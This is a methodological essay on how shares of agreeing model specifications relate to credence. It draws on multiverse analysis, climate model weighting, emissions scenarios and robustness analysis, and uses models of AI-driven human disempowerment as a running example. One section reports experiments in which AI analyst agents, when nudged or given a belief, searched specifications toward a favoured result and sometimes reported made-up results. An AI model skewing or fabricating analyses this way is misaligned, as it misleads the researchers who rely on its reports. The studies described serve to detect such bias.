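In *Reply to Auspurg*, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) object that "what counts as justified is itself heavily contested". Researchers disagree about whether to test a theory of the welfare state on all rich democracies, on the European Union or on Western Europe. They use at least three rival indices of democracy. Leaving out a control variable can bias a result, just as including the wrong one can. Ganslmeier and Vlandas also point out that over 65% of the estimates in Auspurg's restricted family are not statistically significant, so the link between union membership and social spending looks fragile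 even there.

An estimate can miss significance because the sample is small, so the 65% figure doesn't mean that most justified models contradict the link. But they are right that a narrow family of models can assume away the uncertainty the exercise was meant to explore. Okubo thinks both sides have a point. Researchers can write down rules about estimators and samples and check whether an analysis follows them. But whether a variable is a confounder or a consequence depends on how the world works, and the data don't settle it.

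Okubo's remedy is to draw each set of causal assumptions as a diagram and count separately within each, which leaves open how much weight each diagram deserves. For the hurricane names, the effect stays weak and rarely significant under every diagram, so bad specifications don't explain its fragility. For a job training programme, estimates across all specifications range from a loss of about $8,500 to a gain of about $1,700. The sign varies because some specifications ignore what participants earned before the programme, and Okubo found no causal account in the literature that would justify this. The diagrams that treat earlier earnings as a confounder give a gain of around $1,000. For the wages of union members, one in five of all specifications gives a negative effect, but six of the seven diagrams allow an estimate, and all six estimates are positive and significant. The pooled count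 would have made the result look shaky when the researchers actually had an unanswered question about causes.

### Specifications written by AI agents

A researcher can now leave the list of options to AI agents. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that personal choice still affects the denominator, through the instructions the agents receive.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave AI analysts a data set, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. The three data sets covered football referees and skin colour, AI assistance and programming speed, and television news and political views. The analysts ran on four language models, and each received one of five instructions. Three instructions differed only in whether they presented the hypothesis as implausible, neutrally or as plausible. The fourth told the analyst to look for supporting specifications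 within normal practice, and the fifth openly encouraged it to keep searching until it found support. A separate AI auditor then read the record of each run and rejected invalid analyses, such as those with made-up results. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed.

Depending on the data set, the percentage of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 points higher under the most encouraging instruction than under the sceptical one. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs with the two instructions to seek support, compared with less than a quarter of the others. These rejections narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect. If someone pools these runs, the percentage in favour therefore depends partly on how many runs they ordered with each instruction and each model.

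Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found a larger effect of belief alone. They chose four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state and whether coffee is good for health. For each question they wrote two short paragraphs expressing opposing beliefs and assigned each belief to 20 agents. They gave every agent the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously and told none to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, seeing the earlier results as it went, and then chose one of the hundred to report.

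On all four questions, the agents' conclusions leaned towards the beliefs they had been given. For immigration, the gap between the two camps was 0.020, or 72% of the 0.028 gap among 42 human research teams that worked on the same data. A gap of 0.008 remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures so that there was nothing to find. The human benchmark is in dispute, but this doesn't affect the gap among the agents. Critics say the benchmark depends on a coding error, which Borjas and Breznau (2026) deny in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*.

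Reviewers would not have caught most of this. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 final reports (86%), with no significant difference between the camps. A majority of the human reviewers passed 31 of 40 sampled reports. The camps' results were almost identical in the first round but diverged as the search went on, and the final choice widened the gap. This may explain why belief had less effect in the study by Bertran and colleagues, whose analysts did not have to work through a hundred specifications before reporting one. The two teams also used different language models and measured different things, so this is only a guess.

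For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues also collected every specification that the agents had tried, including those of 20 agents with no assigned belief. Review cut the set from about 6,000 specifications to 4,392, and 71% of these gave a negative effect of immigration on support for welfare. The sign depended strongly on whether a specification used the number of immigrants living in a country, which tended to give negative estimates, or the number arriving, which tended to give positive ones. Agents with pro-immigration beliefs used arrivals more often. A third of the agents were assigned a pro-immigration belief, a third an anti-immigration belief and a third none, so a different mix would probably have changed the 71% figure.

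Agents also don't list every option. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) note in *ForkSCOPE* that about a third of 1,120 decisions recovered from Bertran and colleagues' runs did not fit the categories prepared for them. About a fifth of the human specifications on immigration used model types that none of Miao and colleagues' agents tried.

### What the m-value measures

Miao and colleagues want to use such a family to detect reports that someone has picked from its edges. For this they define the m-value, short for multiverse value. Keep the data fixed, and let Π be a stated probability distribution over the analyses that pass review. Write T(A) for the result of an analysis A drawn from Π, and t for the reported result. Then

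m = 2 × the smaller of P(T(A) ≤ t) and P(T(A) ≥ t)

For a p-value, unlike an m-value, the analysis stays fixed and the data vary by chance. One human analysis estimated an effect of immigration 12.2 standard errors below zero. Its m-value was 0.03, so about 1.5% of the agents' specifications gave results at least that far below zero.

If the human analyses were random draws from the agents' distribution, 5% of them would have an m-value below 0.05. The actual figure was 13.5%, and 40% among the statistically significant analyses. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting, but the same pattern might appear if human teams use some methods that the agents don't. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the distribution with another company's agent, 93% of the reports stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold. This is some evidence that the choice of AI system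 matters little, though two systems can favor the same methods and overlook the same alternatives.

An m-value is a frequency over ways of analysing the data, so it does not directly measure whether the claim is true. In the simulated study of inflammation, the true effect was 0.20, and one per cent of the 1,216 estimates were above 0.21. If reviewers had accepted every specification, an analyst who reported 0.21 would have had an m-value of about 0.02 despite being nearly right. An analyst who reported the median estimate, 0.01, would have been badly wrong but had an m-value of about 1. As with the p-value for the hurricanes, getting from an m-value to a credence also requires a judgement of how plausible the claim was beforehand.

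## What do duplicated and correlated specifications do to the count?

Suppose the researcher, to be thorough, writes the temporary need for human work in three mathematical forms. In the first, the need falls to zero in a straight line. In the second, it follows an S-curve, and in the third, it stays constant for thirty years and then vanishes. A temporary need only delays the result, so each form gives the same four answers as the original column. The table now has 20 cells, and 13 of them (65%) end in disempowerment.

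A colleague likewise splits the permanent need into three forms, in which human work stays at a fixed level, declines gradually towards that level, or fluctuates around it. Disempowerment occurs in 9 of the 20 cells in this table, or 45%, so the colleague can report that most specifications do not yield it. The two researchers agree about every mechanism and possibility, yet their headline results contradict each other. Adding more forms of the temporary need would push the share towards 75%, and adding more forms of the permanent need would push it towards 25%, because those are the shares within the two columns.

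Unlike the new level of competition, a duplicate specification adds no new possibility to the table, so there is no reason to change a credence because of it. Someone who gives the temporary need a probability of one third can give each of its three forms one ninth without changing the total. Some Bayesian priors divide weight among similar models in this way.

### Exact copies and near-copies

A person has to judge whether two options are duplicates, meaning that they give the same prediction for the same reason. A computer can run both options under every setting of the other questions and merge them if the results never differ, but this test can also merge options that aren't duplicates. In the original table, "absent" and "temporary" give the same answer in every row, and merging them leaves 8 cells, of which 4 (50%) end in disempowerment. Yet the two options are different claims about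 the coming decades, and a model that also predicted the date of disempowerment would give different results for them.

Near-copies are harder to handle than exact copies, because someone also has to decide how similar two specifications must be to count as one. The re-analysis of the hurricane names in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* enters each of four control variables (year, air pressure, wind speed and damage) unchanged, as a logarithm, as a square root or as a quadratic curve, which gives 256 specifications. After a correction for running so many tests, eight specifications still show a significant effect of feminine names. All eight use the logarithms of wind speed and damage, and their estimates lie between 0.203 and 0.206.

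The eight significant results combine all four treatments of the year with two treatments of pressure. For either treatment of pressure, the estimates agree to within 0.0001 whether the specification uses the year, its logarithm or its square root. Over a few decades, the logarithm of a calendar year is almost a straight line, so these three options are practically the same. The family therefore has closer to 128 distinct specifications than 256, and a reader could fairly count the eight significant results as one.

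A list of the researcher's choices doesn't reliably show which specifications are duplicated or correlated, because two specifications that differ in a single choice can give very different results, while two that differ in every choice can agree. Comparing the results themselves requires a measure of distance, and the re-analysis uses two. One adds up differences in the estimates and their standard errors, and the other is based on how much the uncertainty around the estimates overlaps. The pair of specifications that is furthest apart depends on which measure is used.

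### When features of the world go together

Even without any duplicates, equal counting treats the three questions as independent, although strong competition and irreversible delegation may well go together.

Keep each option for competition and delegation at one half, and give the permanent need for human work a weight of one third, independent of the other two questions. Write j for the joint weight of strong competition and irreversible delegation. Weak competition with reversible delegation must then also have weight j, and the two mixed combinations have 0.5 − j each. From the table, the probability of disempowerment is then 1 − j if the need isn't permanent and j if it is. Overall,

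P(disempowerment) = ⅔(1 − j) + ⅓j = (2 − j)/3

With no correlation, j is 0.25 and the probability is 58%, the same as the share. The probability falls to 53% if j is 0.4 and rises to 63% if j is 0.1.

Disempowerment becomes less likely when the two dangerous features go together because the two safe features then go together too, and in two thirds of the weight a single dangerous feature is enough for disempowerment. If the permanent need had a weight of two thirds instead, the effect would reverse, with j = 0.4 giving 47% and j = 0.1 giving 37%. At a weight of one half, the correlation would make no difference. So there is no general rule for adjusting a share up or down when the assumptions are correlated. A person has to give weights to the combinations and redo the sum.

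### Errors that specifications share

Errors that are correlated across models are a separate problem. When models estimate the same quantity and share assumptions, data or code, a mistake in one is likely to appear in the others. Averaging the estimates cancels errors in opposite directions but does not remove the errors that the models share.

Suppose n models each estimate the same quantity. Their errors average zero and have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of r. The variance of the average error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

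[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

If the errors were independent, the average of m models would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent models that would be as precise as the n correlated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The equivalent number of independent models is n when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1, and it can never exceed 1/r. At r = 0.5, twelve models are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to 2.0. Averaging the twelve reduces the typical error to 74% of a single model's, and adding another 988 reduces it only to 71%.

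Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied dependent sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution. They found that a set of these sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each further source can fall very quickly.

The effective number measures the precision of an average and can't convert a share into a credence. No one can tell from an effective number of 1.8 whether the twelve models' average is 5% or 95%, or how likely the outcome is. The formula also assumes that the models estimate the same thing. It would suit twelve teams' estimates of the date at which people lose control of the economy, but it suits the twelve cells less well because they give one model's answers under rival assumptions. Whether agreement among correlated models is evidence at all is a separate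 question.

### How many climate models are there?

Climate science offers the best evidence about shared errors, because many groups model the same planet and can compare their results with observations. *Climate model genealogy* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) found that what was then the newest generation of models matched observations better than the older models did, and that the poorest models had disappeared. But most of the new models were closely tied to their predecessors, and some shared ideas and code with other models, so they were not independent of one another or of the previous generation. The paper adds that this interdependence "largely goes unnoticed" when people interpret the results.

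Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, took 24 climate models from an earlier generation and compared their simulations of the late twentieth century with observations for 35 quantities, such as rainfall, cloud cover and surface temperature. They mapped the errors for each model and quantity, then measured how similar the maps were.

The models tended to be wrong in the same places. For rainfall, the correlation between a single model's error map and the average error map of all the models ranged from 0.52 to 0.81. The average correlation between two models' error maps was roughly 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity.

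Pennell and Reichler first removed the error pattern common to all 24 models, then measured how similar the remaining errors were. Using two different methods, they estimated that the models were equivalent to about 9 or about 7.5 independent ones. A further model would have added 1% to 1.5% more information, compared with 4.2% if the models had been independent. The pairs with the most similar remaining errors came from the same centre or shared code, so shared origins explain some of the similarity. But Pennell and Reichler also found similarities across the whole set. When they kept the common error in, one of the methods gave the equivalent of only three to four independent models.

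That lower number is more relevant for judging how far the average of all the models could be from the truth, because averaging can't remove the error they share. Even three to four may be too high for this purpose. The method behind that estimate calculates the effective number from the eigenvalues of the table of correlations, which measure how much of the variation lies along each of several unrelated patterns. If all the correlations equal r, the result simplifies to n / (1 + (n − 1)r²). With 24 models and r = 0.5, this is 3.6, while the formula for the precision of an average gives 1.9. The two formulas measure different things, so an "effective number of models" is hard to interpret without knowing which one produced it.

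The effective number of models also depends on what they are predicting. Excluding the common error, estimates for single quantities ranged from about 3 to about 15. They were low for smooth, large-scale quantities such as temperatures high in the atmosphere, and high for patchy ones such as rainfall.

Nobody can repeat this exercise for models of disempowerment, because there is no observed outcome to compare them with, but we can still trace which equations and assumptions they share. Two models that use the same equation for how firms compete probably share any error in it. In the twelve-cell example, the cells share everything except three assumptions, which suggests that r is high but doesn't give its value.

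### Weighting models by performance and independence

Climate scientists call the usual practice of counting each model once "model democracy". In *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) write that this practice assumes the models are reasonably independent, equally plausible and distributed around reality, and that the range of their projections represents our actual uncertainty. They write that, strictly speaking, none of these conditions holds.

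Their alternative gives less weight to models that match observations poorly and to models that resemble others. Let Dᵢ be the distance between model i and the observations, and Sᵢⱼ the distance between models i and j. The weight of model i is proportional to

exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / (1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²))

where the sum runs over all the other models. The numerator rewards good performance. The denominator counts how many times the model is in effect repeated. A model with no close neighbours has a denominator of about 1. Two identical models have a distance of zero, so the denominator is 2 and each gets half the weight. The constant σ_S determines what counts as a near-copy. Two models at a distance of exactly σ_S from each other keep 73% of their weight each, and at twice that distance they keep 98%.

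Knutti and colleagues state that adding an exact copy of a model doesn't change the result. This is not quite true unless the other models are far from the copied one. Suppose two equally good models are σ_S apart, so each has half the total weight. If someone adds an exact copy of the first, the first model and its copy together have 59% of the weight. The formula greatly reduces the effect of duplicates but doesn't always remove it.

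Knutti and colleagues tested model weighting on September sea ice in the Arctic. Some models simulate almost no September ice today, and others simulate more in 2100 than the Arctic has now, so weighting them equally is hard to defend. They measured performance by the amount of ice since 1980, its trend, monthly temperatures and how much those temperatures vary from year to year. Under a medium emissions scenario, the unweighted projections for the end of the century were inconclusive, while the weighted ones suggested a nearly ice-free September by 2100, with a range from zero to about 4 million square kilometres.

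To choose σ_D, which controls how strongly the formula penalizes poor performance, Knutti and colleagues treated each model in turn as the real world and predicted its future from the others. A 5–95% range should contain the "truth" about 90% of the time, which required a σ_D of at least 0.37. Duplicates can distort this test too, since a model is easy to predict when its near-copies are among the predictors. When they allowed only one model per institution, the test gave a σ_D of 0.57, which would make the ranges about 20% wider. They thought that 0.57 might be too cautious and concluded that there is no objective way to choose such values, although their main results held for different choices.

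Brunner and colleagues (2020) later weighted the next generation of climate models by performance and independence, which reduced the projected warming.

For a model of disempowerment, the numerator is mostly unavailable. Knutti and colleagues think equal votes may be the safest option when nobody knows which observations matter for a projection. The denominator could still correct for duplicates, but only with a sensible measure of distance. If the distance between two of the twelve cells depended only on whether they predict disempowerment, the seven cells that do would count as copies and share a single weight, and so would the other five. The weighted share would then be 50%, however many cells the researcher added on either side.

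Knutti and colleagues also worry about a milder version of this problem. Two independent models that are both close to reality will resemble each other, and the formula may penalise them for it. Knutti and colleagues consider this risk small in their own case, where models are typically much further from the observations than duplicates are from each other.

### Weighting emissions scenarios

Databases of emissions scenarios are closer to a family of specifications about AI, since they describe what people and economies might do over the rest of the century and can't be scored against observed outcomes. The scenarios come from integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate. Research groups voluntarily submit them to a database for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC's reports give medians and ranges that governments use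 to set targets.

Sognnaes and Peters (2025), in *Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings*, checked how much these figures depend on the models and studies that supplied the most scenarios. In the IPCC's latest assessment, 1,202 scenarios passed the checks and received a climate assessment. Four models produced two thirds of them, and a single study produced almost half. Of the 97 scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot, 41 came from one model, REMIND.

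The median of those 97 scenarios cuts greenhouse gas emissions by 43% between 2019 and 2030, a figure that countries wrote into the agreement at the 2022 climate summit in Sharm el-Sheikh. Without REMIND, the median cut is 50%, and the median reduction in coal use by 2050 falls from 95% to 83%. That drop is about as large as the difference in coal reduction between the 1.5 °C and 2 °C targets. Some findings hardly depend on which models and studies are included. For example, emissions peak in 2020 in almost all the scenarios, so removing any one model or study doesn't change the median peak year.

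Two remedies that seem obvious, giving each model one vote and giving each study one vote, produce different results. The median year in which greenhouse gas emissions reach net zero is 2098 if each scenario counts equally, 2085 if each study does, and some time after 2100 if each model does. Part of the reason is that the model and the study with the most scenarios fall on opposite sides of the median. Sognnaes and Peters see no clear basis for choosing between these schemes. A pollster who has interviewed too many pensioners can reweight the answers because the share of pensioners in the population is known, but nobody knows what population the scenarios should represent. It could be all the scenarios modellers have published, or every plausible scenario, including those no one has modelled.

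They also point out that researchers built the scenarios to answer different questions, such as what it costs to avoid overshooting a target or what happens if renewable energy keeps getting cheaper. The spread of results therefore doesn't measure uncertainty about a single answer, although readers can easily mistake the percentiles for probabilities. In a summary by CICERO, the Norwegian climate research centre where both work, Sognnaes recommends going back to the original papers to understand what the scenarios mean.

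The most recent attempt at a remedy compares the scenarios themselves instead of their labels. Beath, Smith and colleagues, in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*, a paper from 2026, give each scenario the weight

relevance × quality / diversity penalty

Relevance and quality lie between 0 and 1. The diversity penalty has the same form as the denominator in the climate formula, so two exact copies with no other close neighbours get half the weight each. Beath and colleagues measure similarity by comparing the paths of 15 variables over time, including carbon dioxide emissions, economic output, the carbon price and energy use. Some of these variables move together, so the main results use eight of them.

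The penalty lowers the weight of near-copies like those a fine grid produces. Among the scenarios that return to 1.5 °C after a high overshoot, the five with the lowest weights all come from one model and differ mainly in their carbon budgets, in steps of 50 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Three variants from another model, whose budgets differ in steps of 100 billion tonnes, are among the ten with the highest weights. In a similar case for an earlier report, the IPCC manually excluded 13 scenarios from one group from its emissions statistics because their emissions barely differed.

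With the diversity penalty alone, the median net-zero year for the 97 scenarios moves from 2098 to 2088.

| Method of weighting the 97 scenarios | Median year of net-zero greenhouse gas emissions | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per scenario | 2098 | Sognnaes and Peters |
| One vote per study | 2085 | Sognnaes and Peters |
| One vote per model | After 2100 | Sognnaes and Peters |
| Less weight for similar scenarios | 2088 | Beath and colleagues |

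This median is unusually sensitive because few scenarios reach net zero around 2098. Among the 50 scenarios that do reach net zero within the century, the median moves only from 2071 to 2068, and the median year for carbon dioxide alone barely changes. The dominance of the largest contributors also falls only a little. Beath and colleagues measure it by summing the squares of the contributors' shares, and this index drops by 8–9% for models and by 6–11% for studies, depending on the group of scenarios. One divided by the index gives the effective number of contributors, which is how many equally large contributors would be just as concentrated. For models, this number rises by only about a tenth.

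These weights still depend on judgements about which variables to use, how much each counts, and the radius within which two scenarios are similar. Beath and colleagues base the radius on how far different models diverge when they run the same scenario, and call the result an informed but illustrative choice. They also doubt that near-identical scenarios from different models are always redundant. If two teams reach the same pathway by different routes, removing half of their weight may discard information. They warn that people could choose among several defensible weightings to support the story they prefer.

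A diversity penalty also doesn't measure plausibility. A scenario that resembles no other keeps its full weight even if it relies on barely realistic technology, and Beath and colleagues worry that the penalty could encourage modellers to produce such scenarios. In the disempowerment example, the penalty would reduce the combined weight of the three forms of the temporary need to roughly that of one, but a far-fetched fourth option would keep its full weight.

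## Is agreement among specifications evidence at all?

After discounting every duplicate, a reader may still think that a large share is some evidence for the outcome. If models built in very different ways all predict disempowerment, it seems unlikely that each does so because of a separate error.

The biologist Richard Levins gave this idea its best-known form in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Levins pointed out that every manageable model contains false simplifications, so a modeller often can't tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed using several models that share a biological assumption but simplify differently. If they all reach the same result, it probably comes from the shared assumption. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" and called a result that all the models reach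 a robust theorem.

One of Levins's examples is that species in uncertain environments evolve to live under a wide range of conditions. Three models support this: one with two distinct habitats, one with a continuous range of environments, and one of a single gene with two variants.

Another example shows how agreement can mislead. Two sets of equations, one for a single species and one for predators and prey, imply that species able to grow faster have smaller populations on average. But in both, a high growth rate also makes an overcrowded population crash faster, an effect nobody intended. Adding outside predation to the single-species equation can reverse the result, so Levins refused to call the result a biological fact.

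### What a robust result supports

In *Robustness Analysis*, Weisberg (2005) turns Levins's idea into a procedure. The modeller looks for a result common to a varied group of models, finds the shared structure that produces it, interprets that structure as a claim about the world, and checks what would stop the structure from producing the result. This yields a conditional claim that, other things being equal, the result follows if the structure is present.

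Weisberg's main example is the effect of a pesticide that kills both predators and prey. In the simplest model, the ratio of average predator numbers to average prey numbers is rb/m, where r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators and b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. The pesticide lowers r and raises m, so the ratio falls. A second model limits how many prey the environment can support. This removes the first model's endless population cycles, but the pesticide still lowers the ratio. The ratio also falls in a third model, which limits how much each predator can eat.

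To predict what will happen in a particular lake or field, we still have to find out whether the structure is present there and whether anything overrides it. Weisberg prefers to settle this by observation, but suggests that if a sufficiently varied set of models all contain the structure, the real system very likely has it too. This inference is doubtful when modellers include the structure on purpose. For example, models of competitive delegation all contain competition because modellers built them to study it.

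Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, defend a similar view of economics. They separate substantial assumptions, which describe the causes a modeller cares about, from tractability assumptions, which only make the mathematics manageable. Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry clusters in one region represents transport costs by assuming that a fraction of every shipment is lost on the way. Later economists replaced this with costs that rise in proportion to distance, changed the consumers' preferences, and still found clustering under the same conditions. Clustering therefore seems to depend on transport being costly, a realistic assumption, and much less on goods being lost.

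The twelve specifications of disempowerment mostly vary substantive assumptions, such as whether competition is strong and whether institutions need human work. Agreement across these assumptions doesn't reveal whether the result is a mathematical artefact. The three mathematical forms of a temporary need for human work are closer to what Levins had in mind. A researcher who isn't sure whether the straight-line form drives the result can try an S-curve. If the results match, the researcher can trust the conditional claim more, even though the three forms are still duplicates.

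### Can false models confirm anything?

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober replied to Levins in 1993. As Kuorikoski and colleagues report their argument, we either know that one of the models is true, know that all of them are false, or don't know whether any is true. In the first case, a result that all the models share must be true. In the other two, Orzack and Sober see no reason to count agreement as evidence, since it may reflect "something common among the frameworks" and nothing about the world.

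Levins (1993) argues in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* that useful models are partly true and partly false. Suppose several models share a common core, C, and each adds its own simplification, V₁, V₂ and so on. If C together with each V implies the result R, and the V's cover every admissible alternative, then C alone implies R. If the V's cover only some alternatives, we can still be more confident that C usually leads to R. Levins adds that this strongly supports R only if we are also confident in C.

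An example shows how much depends on that last condition. Suppose a reader gives disempowerment a probability of 0.6 if the core of a model is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. When new versions with other simplifications agree, the reader raises the 0.6 to 0.9. With a credence of 0.5 in the core, the overall probability of disempowerment rises from 35% to 50%. With a credence of 0.1, it rises only from 15% to 18%. The agreeing runs are the same in both cases, so the reader can't get the credence in the core from them.

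Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova pressed the objection further in *Buyer beware* (2011), which Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni quote and answer in *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (2012). Odenbaugh and Alexandrova argue that modellers replace only some of their false assumptions, so the rest may still produce the result. They also doubt that the models are independent, because modellers draw on a standard toolbox and may choose assumptions that preserve the result they want. One of their examples is a theorem that different kinds of auction bring in the same expected revenue. It holds under many variations but fails if the bidders' valuations depend on one another.

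Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that every model has some false assumptions, so requiring the removal of all of them would rule out learning from any model. They consider the auction theorem a success for their method, since the variations showed which assumption the theorem needs. They also think a research community provides some protection, because economists have an incentive to show that a rival's result is fragile. But they partly share the worry about a common framework, and accept that robustness analysis cannot help a field whose researchers never question its core assumptions.

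This reply works better for a long-running debate among rival modellers than for one team that runs a grid of specifications of its own model. That team chose the core, the simplifications and the alternatives, and nobody involved was trying to break the result.

### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), thinks both sides have concentrated too much on independence. He gives the example of the botanist Robert Brown, who saw pollen grains jiggling in water in 1827. Brown tried the pollen of other plants, which ruled out the unusual shape of the first grains as the cause, and then powdered minerals, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. Later experiments changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. By the early twentieth century, the best remaining explanation was that the molecules of the liquid were moving.

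These experiments were far from independent. If vital force had been the cause, seeing one kind of pollen move would have made it much more likely that other kinds would move too. Each new experiment helped because it could rule out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. On Schupbach's account, a new model's agreement counts as evidence for the same reason. The favoured hypothesis should lead us to expect the new model to agree, and some rival explanation of the earlier agreement should lead us to expect it not to.

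So if a critic objects that the model lets no government intervene, a thirteenth specification that changes only the growth rate of AI capabilities does little to answer the objection. A specification that lets a government intervene and still ends in disempowerment does answer it.

Philosophers still disagree about how far this reasoning extends to models. Dethier's *The Unity of Robustness* argues that agreement among suitably varied models confirms a hypothesis just as agreement among experiments does. Harris's *Robustness Reexamined* (2025) examines the limits of Schupbach's account for models. In 2021, Harris had argued that two derivations with the same core can't be independent in the way Kuorikoski and colleagues require, because success with one makes success with the other more likely. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* concedes this point but argues that agreement can still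 raise confidence a little. High confidence would require showing that every false assumption is independent.

McLoone, Orzack and Sober raised a more basic objection in 2025. As Lehtinen (2026) reports it in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, whether a model implies a result is a matter of logic, so a perfect reasoner would already know the answer, and a derivation couldn't change the reasoner's credence. Lehtinen answers that real modellers are not perfect reasoners and do learn from derivations that the result depends on the core and not on certain simplifications. This strengthens the link from core to result, but the support is non-empirical, and the change is negligible if everyone already expected those simplifications to be irrelevant. To support a claim about the world, the modeller also needs empirical evidence for the core.

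Lehtinen's modest defence seems right. The results of a complicated model can surprise its author, who can then reasonably change a credence. But someone who could have predicted the result of every run from the equations learns nothing from finding that 90% of the specifications predict the outcome.

### Three specifications that agree

Bayes' theorem shows how much agreement can matter. Suppose a reader initially thinks an outcome has a 20% chance of occurring. Each specification has a 0.8 chance of predicting the outcome if it will occur and a 0.4 chance if it won't. Each prediction that it will occur then doubles the odds, because such a prediction is twice as likely if the outcome will occur as if it won't.

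A starting credence of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. If three independent specifications all predict the outcome and each doubles the odds, the odds rise by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, to 2 to 1, which is a credence of 67%. "Independent" here means that if you already knew whether the outcome would occur, learning one specification's prediction would not help you guess another's. If the three specifications always make the same prediction, the second and third add no evidence, so the odds double only once, to 1 to 2, and the credence is 33%.

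| Relation among the three specifications | Chance that all say yes if the outcome is coming | Chance that all say yes if it isn't | Credence after three yeses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.512 | 0.064 | 67% |
| Equal chance of being independent or standing together | 0.656 | 0.232 | 41% |
| Stand or fall together | 0.8 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Independent if the outcome is coming, together if it isn't | 0.512 | 0.4 | 24% |

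In the last row, three agreeing specifications are weaker evidence than one. If the outcome won't happen, a shared error makes the second and third specifications repeat the first one's mistake every time. If it will happen, they both agree with a correct first prediction only 64% of the time. Their agreement with the first prediction therefore makes a shared error more likely.

The same arithmetic illustrates Schupbach's point. Suppose that 0.3 of the 0.4 chance of a false yes comes from one suspicious assumption and 0.1 from other errors. A second specification drops the assumption but would repeat every yes that didn't depend on it. The chance that both give a correct yes is then 0.8, and the chance that both give a false one is 0.1. If both give a yes, the credence is 67%, the same as after a yes from each of three independent specifications. Lehtinen objects that Schupbach's formal treatment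 makes the new agreement nearly certain if the favoured hypothesis is right, which is plausible only for very similar models. If the second specification would repeat a correct yes only half the time but still repeat the other errors, the chances are 0.4 and 0.1 and the credence is 50%.

### Where the reliabilities would come from

Forecasters can estimate such chances for a rain model by counting how often it predicted rain on wet days and on dry days. Nobody can do this for disempowerment, because it has never happened. Anyone who assigned the chances anyway would need to know how often models of this kind predict disempowerment when it is coming, how often they predict it when it isn't, and how often different models make the same mistake.

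The rate of false alarms matters most. If a specification has a 0.8 chance of predicting disempowerment whether or not it is coming, a hundred agreeing specifications leave a credence of 20% unchanged. A researcher could look for false alarms by applying the same equations to earlier changes, such as the mechanisation of farming and industry, to see whether they wrongly predict that people lost control of their institutions. But there are few such cases, the researcher knows how they ended, and earlier machines replaced much less human judgement than AI might. It would also help to know whether the researcher would have published a model that predicted no disempowerment. If not, all the published models would predict disempowerment whether or not it was coming.

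Kuorikoski and colleagues acknowledge a further difficulty in their 2010 paper, which is that whether a set of assumptions implies a result isn't a random event with a frequency. They therefore treat the probabilities as the modeller's uncertainty before doing the derivation. The 0.8 and 0.4 would then be judgements, and careful people could choose other numbers. Three independent yeses raise the credence from 20% to only 37% if the chance of a false alarm is 0.6 instead of 0.4, but to 94% if that chance is 0.2.

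Even people who agreed on 0.8 and 0.4, and on independence, couldn't calculate the new credence from the share alone. If two of three specifications predict the outcome, the credence rises from 20% to 25%. If twenty of thirty do, it rises to 82%, although the share is 67% both times. A split of seven to five, the same share as in the twelve-cell table, lowers the credence to 12%. A negative prediction is three times as likely if the outcome isn't coming (0.6 against 0.2), so it moves the odds more than a positive prediction does, and the share has to exceed 61% before the credence rises. Agreement can change a credence, but the size and direction of the change depend on the number of specifications, their reliability and their shared errors, which the share doesn't show.

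## Does weighting by judgement work better than counting votes?

Vote counting is a well-known problem in reviews of medical and social research. Reviewers would collect the studies of a treatment, count those that found a statistically significant benefit, and conclude that the treatment worked if the proportion was large. In 1980, when this was the usual method, the statisticians Hedges and Olkin showed that it can become less reliable as studies accumulate.

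Counting votes can become less accurate as studies are added if the studies have low power, meaning a low chance of finding a significant effect that really exists. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, re-examined 38 papers on whether people who understand their situation better also perform better. The median sample was 24 people and the overall correlation was 0.29. If that is the true correlation, a study of 24 people has a 41% chance of finding it significant. A reviewer who accepts the effect only if most studies are significant would then be right 41% of the time with one study, 37% with three independent studies, 27% with eleven and about 3% with 101. Accuracy falls because, as studies are added, the share that are significant tends to get closer to 41%, which is less than half. Averaging the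 correlations from the same eleven studies would detect the effect more than 99% of the time.

Voters have the same problem. Shapley and Grofman explain in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy* that if each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

### What a vote count discards

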